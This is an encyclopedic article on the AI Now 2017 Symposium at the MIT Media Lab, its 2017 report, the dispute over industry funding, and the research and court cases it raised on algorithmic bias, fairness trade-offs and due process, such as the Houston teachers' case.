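# The AI Now 2017 Symposium on rights, labor and bias in artificial intelligence

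## What the symposium was, who spoke and what record survives

The AI Now 2017 Symposium was a one-day meeting on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), held at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, convened it through the AI Now Initiative, which they had founded and which later became the AI Now Institute. According to the Institute, over 100 people from industry, universities, civil society and government spent the day in a closed experts workshop, then joined an evening programme that was free and open to the public. The AI Ethics and Governance Fund, the MacArthur Foundation and the Media Lab funded the symposium. In October 2017 AI Now published the AI Now 2017 Report on the same themes.

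### The first symposium, in 2016

Crawford and Whittaker had chaired an earlier symposium at New York University on 7 July 2016. Their partners were two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Economic Council, and the university's Information Law Institute. GeekWire reported that it was the last of four AI workshops the OSTP co-hosted that year, after those in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. As in 2017, a closed day for about 100 experts was followed by a public evening. The AI Now Institute's page on the 2016 event lists its subjects as inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare. For 2017 the organisers kept labor and ethics but replaced inequality and healthcare with "bias and inclusion" and "rights and liberties".

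The guest list changed more between 2016 and 2017 than the subjects did. Numerous White House officials attended in 2016, but no serving White House official came in 2017, with Donald Trump in office, according to PBS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* (2017). In the text of their opening talk, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*, the founders, Crawford and Whittaker (2017), described the federal policy process they had joined the year before as stalled.

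### What the organisers meant by AI and by "near-term"

The same talk loosely defines AI as a "grab-bag of techniques" that includes machine learning. A machine learning program derives its rules from examples, called training data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person has written. The founders worried that a system that learns from police records of street searches will learn whatever prejudice went into the searches. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) defines AI more broadly, including everything from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks, which are large webs of simple computing units adjusted on data.

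The report's definition of AI is broad enough to include a score that a court uses to predict reoffending, which may be little more than a weighted sum of answers to a questionnaire. The score's failures therefore count as failures of AI, though they may provide very little evidence about how a neural network behaves.

Computer scientists often use "black box" for a model whose inner workings even its makers cannot interpret. Campolo and colleagues used it mainly for a system that the public and the people it affects cannot examine. They included models that an agency adopts without review, systems it licenses from a vendor and procedures its own staff write. In this sense, even a short formula is a black box if a vendor keeps it secret, and a complicated model might not be one if outsiders can audit it.

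The "near-term" decisions discussed at the 2016 symposium were those of the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). Crawford called its subjects "the structural issues of the present." The horizon was shorter in 2017. Workshop guests were told beforehand to consider which issue their community most needed to address within twelve months, and the founders took nearly all the examples in their opening talk from the year just past.

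A horizon of that length left out the risks of AI much more capable than anything in use in 2017, such as people losing control of it. No workshop theme or evening panel was about these risks. In a press release from the AI Now Institute (2017), Whittaker gave the organisers' reason, saying that talk of AI risk showed "a tendency to focus on the distant future" while critical institutions were already adopting systems with no agreed methods for testing them. The article *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?* summarises a later podcast interview in which both founders made the same case, that people should discuss what AI is doing in schools, policing and hiring before they discuss far-off superintelligence.

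That is a fair argument about priorities, since researchers can measure a harm that is already happening, but it gives no reason to think the later risks are small. Others were already working on those risks. PBS, in its article on the symposium, mentioned OpenAI, then a non-profit company, as having the task of exploring the safety of artificial general intelligence.

### The workshop, the evening and the speakers

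Briana Vecchione, a civic technology fellow at Microsoft who took part in the symposium, wrote the fullest account of the daytime sessions, *AINow Symposium Recap*. She reports that guests gave short "flash talks" on the four themes (bias and inclusion, labor and automation, rights and liberties, ethics and governance), followed by a group discussion. The discussion soon turned to the uneven distribution of power in the design of AI systems. Participants wanted a definition of malpractice for the field and a better understanding of how people measure, collect and sample data. They also debated how to counter economic displacement. Without naming speakers, Vecchione lists about a dozen statements from the discussion, including the question of what an "algorithmically-mediated public space" would look like. The list shows what participants were thinking about but is poor evidence of what they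 agreed on.

Places for the evening ran out in advance, and the event page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Now* (2017), directed latecomers to a waiting list and a livestream. After the founders' talk came three panels, which Wright (2017), in *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*, had announced a month earlier:

- "Bias Traps in AI", on how to understand bias in AI systems and why it matters to real people.
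- "Governance Gaps Under Trump", on what the new administration and Brexit had changed for AI policy.
- "Rights and Liberties in an Automated World", on how to preserve basic rights when automated systems make decisions in healthcare, criminal justice, labor and education.

Labor was one of the four workshop themes but had no evening panel of its own. It appeared only as one item in the description of the third panel, and the founders discussed it in the rights portion of their talk. It did have a daytime panel, whose question session survives as a separate 17-minute video.

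| Speaker | Contribution | Part of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker | Introduction to the workshop; opening talk of the evening; closing remarks | Workshop and evening |
| Joi Ito, director of the Media Lab | Welcome on behalf of MIT | Uncertain |
| Molly Wright Steenson, historian of design | "What We Know About AI" | Probably workshop |
| Karen Levy, sociologist | "Working With and Against AI" | Probably workshop (labor) |
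| Kate Darling, researcher in robot ethics | "AI and Public Perception" | Probably workshop |
| Trevor Paglen, artist | "Invisible Images", on the ethics of autonomous vision systems | Probably workshop (ethics) |
| Sendhil Mullainathan, economist | Talk under the title of the rights panel | Probably evening, third panel |
| Genevieve Bell, anthropologist | Talk under the title of the rights panel | Probably evening, third panel |
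| Nicole Wong, former deputy chief technology officer at the White House | Remarks on consent to data use and on the new administration | Probably evening, second panel |
| Terrell McSweeny, member of the Federal Trade Commission | Remarks on which choices to leave to machines | Probably evening, second panel |
| Vanita Gupta, former senior official at the Justice Department | Remarks on the role of the private sector | Probably evening, second panel |

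Many of these placements are inferences. The talks by Levy, Darling and Paglen each last five to six minutes, which fits the flash talks that Vecchione describes; Steenson's lasts eight. Mullainathan and Bell spoke in the evening if the title on their videos refers to the panel of the same name. PBS quotes Wong, McSweeny and Gupta but doesn't say which session they spoke in, so their placement on the governance panel is based only on their subject.

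The PBS article also quotes the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney on the need to test algorithms as consumer products are tested, but she said this at the 2016 event, as GeekWire had reported. The article quotes Ryan Calo and Ed Felten at length on regulation, but they seem to have been talking to the reporter rather than speaking at the symposium.

AI Now's archive has videos from both halves of the day. The recording of the whole evening, *AI Now 2017*, runs for two hours and 38 minutes, and the bias panel is also available as a separate 33-minute video. The founders' talk is available as a published text and as a 16-minute video, Crawford and Whittaker's *This Moment in Artificial Intelligence*.

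### The new institute and the 2017 report

The founders closed that talk by announcing a research institute in New York. Its first partner would be the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and campaigns over constitutional rights. The institute would study bias and inclusion, labor and automation, basic rights and liberties, and critical infrastructure and safety. The last of these replaced the workshop's topic of ethics and governance.

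New York University celebrated the launch of the AI Now Institute on 15 November 2017. Six of the university's schools supported the institute, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, and Nicole Wong sat on its advisory board. AI Now has since become independent of the university. It publishes policy research and argues for curbs on the power of large technology companies. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, made that argument about the companies that build the largest AI models.

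The 2017 report came out on 18 October, four weeks before the launch, with support from the MacArthur Foundation. Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford wrote it, and Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas edited it. It opens with ten recommendations, followed by a summary and a chapter on each of the four workshop themes. The first chapter, on labor, is about six pages long, and the longest, on rights and liberties, is about nine.

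In the report, Campolo and colleagues thanked the participants for informing their views, but they presented the recommendations as the institute's own, and their chapters focus on research from the preceding year. A claim in the report therefore isn't evidence that anyone made it at the Media Lab in July.

### The dispute over independence

Crawford and Whittaker both worked for companies that develop and sell AI. They disclosed this on the title page of the 2017 report, which lists their posts at Microsoft and Google beside their university ones. The best-known attack on the independence of this kind of research came two years later and mainly targeted the symposium's host.

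In 2019 Joi Ito resigned as director of the Media Lab after the press revealed his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group on AI ethics, then wrote *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) for The Intercept. Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on its products. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost the makers little, or restrict and even ban it. According to Ochigame, companies can accept either of the first two options, and research that presents the problem as a "bias" for engineers to correct helps keep the discussion on those two.

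The most concrete evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded and the Media Lab had joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithmic risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and colleagues at the lab opposed such scores altogether. One of them objected that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ito shared some of this unease and wrote privately of the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member.

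Ochigame mentions AI Now in only part of one sentence of the article, saying that a Microsoft researcher co-founded it and that Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind partly funded it. Ito did not answer requests for comment, nor did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped to set up the Partnership. Microsoft declined to comment. Among other concessions, Ochigame acknowledged unprompted that some of the research was "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the article in *Economies of Virtue*.

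The fund that helped pay for the symposium was a joint project of the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Ochigame presented it as part of the same system. A 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth gives that charge some support. The fund raised $26 million, including $10 million from Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board, and $10 million from Luminate, a foundation that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder. It awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, and about $14.5 million of that went to the two institutions that ran the fund.

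But the evaluators also described the fund as a possible counterweight to industry, and some of the results they list are hard to reconcile with a lobbying effort. One grantee in four linked its work to a specific change in policy or practice. The examples include a ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts, the sort of restriction that, according to Ochigame, the companies wanted to prevent. It is less clear how strong this evidence is, because the grantees supplied the examples themselves, 18% of them reported no effect beyond their own publications and products, and the evaluators' client was the Miami Foundation, which had managed the fund's money.

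AI Now's later recommendations are a more direct test. The first of the ten is that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using black box systems, and the last is that ethical codes need strong oversight behind them. Neither reads like a defence of voluntary principles. Several others do fall within the milder kind of regulation, such as trials before a product's release and monitoring after it. Even the first allows a risk score that outsiders can audit, whereas Ochigame's group wanted no such scores in pretrial decisions at all. Industry money evidently did not stop AI Now from proposing a restriction, though a vendor could hope to satisfy it by opening its system to review.

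## What the symposium meant by bias, and whether it can be removed

At the workshop, Vecchione noted a call for more discussion of "different definitions of bias". Campolo and colleagues distinguished two in the 2017 report. In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate. It arises, for example, when a sample over-represents part of a population, so that a program trained on the faces of one racial group is less accurate on everyone else's. In law and everyday speech, bias means judging people by prejudice instead of by the facts. They used the second sense in their chapter and warned that some people have an interest in limiting the discussion to the first, which sounds more neutral.

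Statistical bias and unfairness often occur together, but a model can be unfair without being statistically biased. A lender's model may predict defaults correctly and therefore turn away people whose poverty results from past discrimination. Many would call that outcome unfair, even though the model makes no statistical error. Much of the disagreement about removing bias arises because better sampling can reduce statistical bias but can't settle how a lender ought to treat those borrowers.

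### Where bias comes from

Vecchione lists four sources of bias that researchers examined in the workshop. She gives little more than their names, but work from those years provides an example of each:

- **Skewed training data.** Companies including Google and Facebook measured their face recognition on a collection of over 13,000 photographs. According to PBS's *Ghosts in the Machine*, 83% of the photographs were of white people and nearly 78% were of men.
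- **Unequal error rates.** PBS cites a 2012 study of three face recognition algorithms in use by law enforcement, which were 5–10% less accurate on black faces than on white ones. A 2010 government analysis had found the reverse for some algorithms.
- **Feedback from earlier predictions.** Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the policing program PredPol on Oakland's records of drug crime. It directed officers to the neighbourhoods where police had already recorded most offences, though survey data suggested that drug use was spread far more evenly. Any new arrests there would then have entered the data.
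- **Accumulated disadvantage.** In Florida, a driver with a clean record and a low credit score paid on average $1,552 more for insurance than one with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. As the data scientist Cathy O'Neil told PBS, such a premium can lead to debt, a still lower score and worse job prospects.

The list leaves out bias unrelated to data about the people affected. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2016), which the 2017 report cites, Lambrecht and Tucker ran a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology. More men than women saw it because other advertisers bid up the price of reaching young women and the delivery program was designed to keep costs down, so cleaner training data would not have helped.

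Campolo and colleagues got one of their medical examples backwards. They wrote that African Americans with sickle cell anaemia are overdiagnosed with diabetes because the studies behind the diagnosis excluded them. The paper they cite, by Lacy and colleagues (2017), is about people with sickle cell trait, who carry one copy of the gene and usually have no symptoms. A standard blood test reads too low for them, so doctors are more likely to miss their diabetes than to overdiagnose it. The general point still holds, because a test calibrated on one population can give wrong results for another.

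Vecchione's only comment on the evening panel "Bias Traps in AI" is that it and the other two panels covered much of the same ground as the workshop. She attributes no argument to any panellist. The press was no more help. Miami Herald's *Need a job?* (2017), published three days later, relied on what the founders and O'Neil had told MIT Technology Review. The opening talk is therefore the clearest source for the case the audience heard, and it relied on three main examples.

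### Stereotypes in word embeddings

Crawford and Whittaker began with research showing that language programs associate "woman" with "nurse" and "man" with "doctor". Such programs have to turn words into numbers. A word embedding does this by giving each word a vector, a list of often 300 numbers that works as a position in space. During training, the program adjusts the vectors over billions of words of text until words that appear in similar contexts are close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

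In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested a word embedding trained on about 840 billion words from the web. For each word, they took its average cosine similarity to one set of words, such as "she" and "woman", and subtracted its average similarity to another, such as "he" and "man". Women's names were closer to words about family, and men's names to words about careers. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women.

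So the embedding described the American labour market fairly accurately. It was biased in the moral sense only if someone used it for a task where that description should not count, such as ranking job applicants.

The pairing of doctor and nurse is weaker evidence when it comes from an analogy puzzle ("man is to doctor as woman is to what?"). *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) pointed out that the usual software can't return "doctor" because it excludes every word in the question. Without that restriction, it returned "doctor". The measurements by Caliskan and colleagues don't depend on such puzzles, so the talk's claim about stereotypes holds.

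### Criminals from headshots

The second example was *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The founders gave the accuracy as 90%, and the best of four classifiers reached 89.5%. Wu and Zhang had photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them criminals. The criminals' pictures came from the police, including 330 of wanted suspects, and the other 1,126 came from the web.

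That difference in origin is enough to make the result unreliable, because a classifier can score well by learning to tell the two sources of photographs apart. Bowyer and colleagues made this objection in *The "Criminality From Face" Illusion* (2020). In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), which the 2017 report cites, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly. A smile widens the mouth, which affects one of the features that Wu and Zhang found to differ between the groups.

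Even if the 89% figure were genuine, the program would be of little use. Suppose that 360 men in 100,000 are criminals, and that the program flags 89% of them and wrongly flags 7% of everyone else. It would flag about 320 criminals and nearly 7,000 other men, so a flagged man would have a 4.4% chance of being a criminal. Wu and Zhang made much the same calculation in reply to their critics. The founders mentioned none of these flaws and attacked Wu and Zhang's remark that machine learning "is neutral". The founders were right to distrust the study, but the flaws in its design were a better reason to distrust it than that remark.

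### Chicago's list and automation bias

The third example was about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is shown to be wrong. Crawford and Whittaker said that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had found Chicago's predictive policing "completely ineffective" at reducing violent crime. It had increased "harassment and arrest", and the police had adopted it even though it was not working.

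*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examined a list that the Chicago police drew up in 2013 of 426 people whom a model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. Saunders and colleagues compared them with similar people who were not on the list, and also looked for a change in the city's homicide trend. They found no effect on homicides. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects in open cases.

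"Completely ineffective" is therefore a fair summary of the pilot, but too strong a verdict on prediction. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the study could show little about what a well-run programme would achieve. The list also predicted homicide victims poorly, as only three of the 405 later victims were on it. The finding on arrests supports only half of the talk's other claim, because Saunders and colleagues did not test for harassment.

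The Chicago pilot doesn't work as an example of automation bias. Officers would have had to trust the list despite evidence that it was wrong, but the evaluation came out three years after the pilot began, and it found that many officers had made little use of the list.

O'Neil's comment in the Miami Herald that people trust algorithms "too much" is consistent with experimental evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that students in a simulated cockpit without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while those with a mostly reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% when it failed to alert them. But people can also trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who made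 worse ones. Overtrust is a real danger, but it seems to depend on whether people notice the errors.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Suppose a test flags 60% of the true cases in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are true cases. The test treats the groups alike by both measures, but half the people in group A are true cases, compared with a fifth of those in group B.

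| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Someone who is not a true case is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group (the base rate), *v* the share of flags that are correct and *t* the share of true cases flagged, then the false positive rate equals *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*. With *v* and *t* both at 0.6, this comes to 0.4 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 40% for group A (*p* = 0.5) and 10% for group B (*p* = 0.2). If base rates differ and some flags are wrong, a test that flags any true cases can't have the same *v*, *t* and false positive rate in both groups.

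The test could instead equalise the false positive rate and the share of flags that are correct. But to bring group A's false positive rate down to 10% with 60% of flags still correct, it would have to flag only 15% of A's true cases instead of 60%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. One might want a given score to mean the same probability in every group, true cases to have the same average score in every group, and people who are not true cases to have the same average score in every group. All three are possible only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

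The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, arose because its critics and defenders relied on different measures of fairness. "Everybody is in some sense right," Andrew Selbst, who edited the 2017 report, told PBS.

The opening talk did not mention the conflict, although Mullainathan spoke at the symposium. A workshop participant said that there is no "perfect fairness", which is not the same as the theorem. Campolo and colleagues wrote that choosing a definition inherently involves trade-offs and cited Kleinberg and colleagues in a footnote, without stating the conditions. Elsewhere in the chapter they call COMPAS "racially-biased", as if the choice of measure were settled.

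### Can data be "scrubbed to neutral"?

Crawford and Whittaker told the audience that models take on the culture of the text or images they learn from, so "scrubbing them to neutral" is not simple. One of their favourite examples was an app that maps financial crime instead of street crime, which makes Boston's financial district a hotbed. Someone has to decide which crimes to map, and cleaning the data cannot make that decision neutral. Narayanan, who co-wrote the embeddings study, went further in Stanford CIS's *In 2017, society started taking AI bias seriously*, calling it "almost definitional" that machine learning picks up human biases.

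Deleting race or gender from the data is the simplest remedy, but it often fails because other variables, such as postcodes, carry the same information. It also makes the remaining bias harder to detect. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) instead found the direction in an embedding that separates words like "he" from words like "she", and removed that component from words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles. The share of the program's analogies that most raters judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. But Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this method hid much of the bias rather than removing it. Words that had leaned male still clustered together, as did words that had leaned female, and a simple algorithm could sort the most strongly gendered words into the right group 92.5% of the time.

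Technical correction has worked much better with faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. The companies knew the correct answers and could train their programs towards them, but there is no agreed list of correct associations for a word like "nurse".

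Large language models, which write text and now do much of what embeddings were once used for, show the same pattern. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models trained to avoid open prejudice. When asked to pair names or groups with words from two lists, the models still produced widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. This supports the founders' view, at least for the training methods of the time.

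*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives the best evidence on the other side. In simulated hiring decisions with realistic detail, some models favoured black over white and female over male applicants, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. Karvonen and Marks then found the directions for race and gender inside the models and neutralised them while the models ran, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with words. This usually reduced the gap to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. The target was again clear, because the same CV should get the same answer whatever the name on it.

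Treating all groups the same is sometimes the wrong target. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* by Wang and colleagues (2025) has 16,000 questions that test whether a model correctly identifies when groups should be treated differently, as some laws require. Existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at this. AI Now's founders seem to have been right that no general method of removing bias will produce a neutral model. It is still worth trying to correct particular decisions, where people can often agree on what counts as an error.

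### Does a more diverse field build fairer systems?

Campolo and colleagues argued that developers' interests and experiences "will necessarily be reflected" in the AI they create. They reported that women in the United States were about 18% of computer science graduates and 11% of computer engineers. African Americans and Hispanics held 11% of technology jobs but made up 27% of the population. The opening talk praised AI4ALL, a programme that introduces young women and people of color to AI.

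There is some evidence that outsiders notice problems others miss. Joy Buolamwini, who is black, began her research on faces after a robot that could detect her light-skinned roommates had trouble detecting her, according to PBS. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill and colleagues (2020) tested whether such people also write fairer code by having about 400 engineers build programs to predict people's mathematical ability. Biased training data caused most of the bias. Women and minority engineers did not produce less biased predictions than others, but errors were correlated within demographic groups, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. The task was artificial and did not include deciding which systems to build, where diversity might matter more.

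The field has changed slowly. In *AI's Missing Link* (2024), the think tank Interface put women at 22% of AI professionals worldwide and under 14% of senior executives in AI. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reported in *High Tech, Low Inclusion* (2024) that black and Hispanic workers held about 17% of American high-tech jobs in 2022. That suggests progress from the 11% in the 2017 report, but the two reports may define the sector differently.

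### What became of the recommendations on bias

Five of the report's ten recommendations are mainly about bias. According to AI Now Institute's *2017 symposium* (2017), the report included recommendations that came from discussions at the event, though the page doesn't identify them.

Recommendation 5, for standards to track where training datasets come from and how developers use them, had the most direct follow-up. Crawford and Vecchione co-wrote *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every dataset come with a document on its origin, contents and intended uses. Many researchers adopted the idea. Since August 2025, European Union law has also required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is much less than the full life-cycle record the report recommended.

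Testing before release (recommendation 2) is common among large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model fills gaps in a story with stereotypes. However, the companies choose the tests, and a good score on BBQ is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a hospital or a bank.

Recommendation 3 was that companies should keep monitoring their systems after release, using open methods and remaining accountable to the public. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024) studied real use of ChatGPT by comparing its answers to users with different names, and found harmful stereotypes in roughly one case in a thousand. But OpenAI carried out that study on its own product. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were most secretive about training data,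 computing power and what happens once people use their models.

Recommendation 6 called for research on bias beyond "a narrowly technical approach". AI Now returned to the limits of technological fixes in a chapter of its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018). The US standards agency NIST accepted much of the argument in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which treats institutions and human judgement as sources of bias alongside data. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for AI risks.

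Recommendation 8, that companies, universities and conferences release data on who works in AI, has fared worst. Large technology companies published yearly figures for some time, usually for technical staff as a whole rather than for AI teams. In November 2025 Wired reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing them.

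## Rights and liberties, and who should govern the systems that affect them

A system that treats every group alike can still get one person's case wrong, perhaps because a clerk typed in the wrong data. The rights part of the symposium was about what that person can do next. In their opening talk, Crawford and Whittaker asked what due process rights people will have against a system that can pull up their record before anyone suspects them of anything. Due process is a person's legal right to notice of a government decision against them and a fair chance to contest it.

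### The argument against black box systems

Neither the talk nor the 2017 report sets the argument out in steps, but the first recommendation in the report seems to rest on something like this:

1. Public bodies use automated systems to decide about people, or to guide the officials who decide.
2. When such a decision takes away something the law protects, such as liberty or a job, the person has a right to contest it.
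3. Nobody can effectively contest a decision without being able to examine how it came about.
4. The people affected by a black box system cannot examine it.
5. So agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should not use black box systems.

The recommendation is broader than the argument for it. It covers even a program that only forecasts how many patients a hospital will admit, which takes nothing from anyone. Campolo and colleagues also asked, at minimum, for public "auditing, testing, and review", which is different from letting people contest their own cases. An audit may show that a tool is right nine times in ten without showing whether it was right about a particular defendant.

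One objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Ed Felten, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, told PBS that AI can be "transparent and analyzable" in a way that decisions in a human brain are not. A tester can rerun software with one fact changed to see whether the result changes, but nobody can rerun a bail hearing that way to check whether the judge's stated reasons were the real ones. This advantage counts in software's favour only if someone outside the agency may run the tests, so it doesn't support secrecy.

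The objection is harder to answer when the machine also does better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2017) estimated that New York judges could jail about 42% fewer defendants before trial, with no increase in crime, if they followed an algorithm's ranking of risk. Refusing to use such a tool would keep many people in jail who could otherwise be free. Campolo and colleagues replied that accuracy is hard to measure here, because only the defendants whom judges release have a chance to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues had tried to deal with this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The report's better reply, taken from the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, is that no prediction can settle how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. And the recommendation would allow an accurate tool if its owner opened it to review.

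People can also test a system without explaining it. A driver can dispute a speeding fine by having an engineer check the camera, and neither the driver nor the court needs to understand its electronics. So it seems the third premise should require a chance to test the decision rather than an explanation of it. A federal court in Texas had taken much the same view two months before the symposium.

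### The Houston teachers' case

Crawford and Whittaker presented the Texas case as a sign of progress. They said a judge had ruled that teachers have a due process right to challenge "algorithmic performance rankings".

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly on a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher adds to students' test scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the software company SAS compared the average growth in a class's scores with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A ratio of 2 or more put a teacher "well above" average, a ratio below −2 put one "well below", and anything from −1 up to 1 counted as no detectable difference.

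Because a teacher's result is divided by its standard error, the rating depends on the amount of data as well as on the teaching. Suppose two teachers' students both fall 4 points short of the expected growth. If the standard error is 1.6 for the first teacher and 5 for the second, the first has a ratio of −2.5 and gets the lowest rating, while the second has a ratio of −0.8 and is in the middle group.

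Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Yet the district never checked the scores SAS produced, and SAS kept its program secret even from the district. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the results. To correct an error, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score.

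On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the district's motion for summary judgment, a request to win without a trial. He relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test after the samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith agreed that teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, and he let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. He wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the proper remedy would then be to overturn the district's policy.

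He dismissed the teachers' other claims: that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, that the standard was too vague, and that the district had denied them equal protection. The constitutional test of rationality is very lenient, and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

The founders described the ruling fairly well, but they made it sound more final and more general than it was. Smith had not yet ordered the district to do anything. He recognised a right to check that a score was correctly calculated when a job depended on it, but not a right to dispute whether growth in test scores is a good measure of teaching, which was arguably the more important question. Inspecting a system can show that it follows its formula even if the formula is a poor one.

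The two sides settled in October 2017, before the case reached trial, according to a union announcement reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reported that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

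Education Week (2017) counted the suit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had filed around the same time. Because the parties settled, no appeals court ruled on Smith's reasoning, and no other court has to follow it. In an earlier case, a federal court in Idaho found in 2016 that a formula the state used to set Medicaid budgets for disabled adults violated due process. The ACLU was still citing the Idaho cuts at its 2025 summit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025).

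### Risk scores in the courts

The founders did not mention *State v. Loomis* (2016), which had the opposite outcome. Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the tool's maker kept the weights secret. The court reasoned that the score had not determined the sentence and that Eric Loomis could check the answers about himself used to calculate the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal two weeks before the symposium.

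Houston's school district had also argued that its score was only one factor, but Smith rejected this because the district had a published target for removing low-scoring teachers. A sentencing judge has no such target, so a defendant can hardly prove how much the score mattered. Oddly, a teacher who might lose a job in Houston therefore had a stronger claim to test the score than a man facing prison in Wisconsin. Campolo and colleagues also cited Rebecca Wexler's research on courts that let companies use trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants.

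European courts have since dealt with both problems. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator has to see the material and weigh the company's interest against the person's. The 2025 ruling also largely settled whether the EU's data protection law contains a right to explanation, which the 2017 report had described as an open debate.

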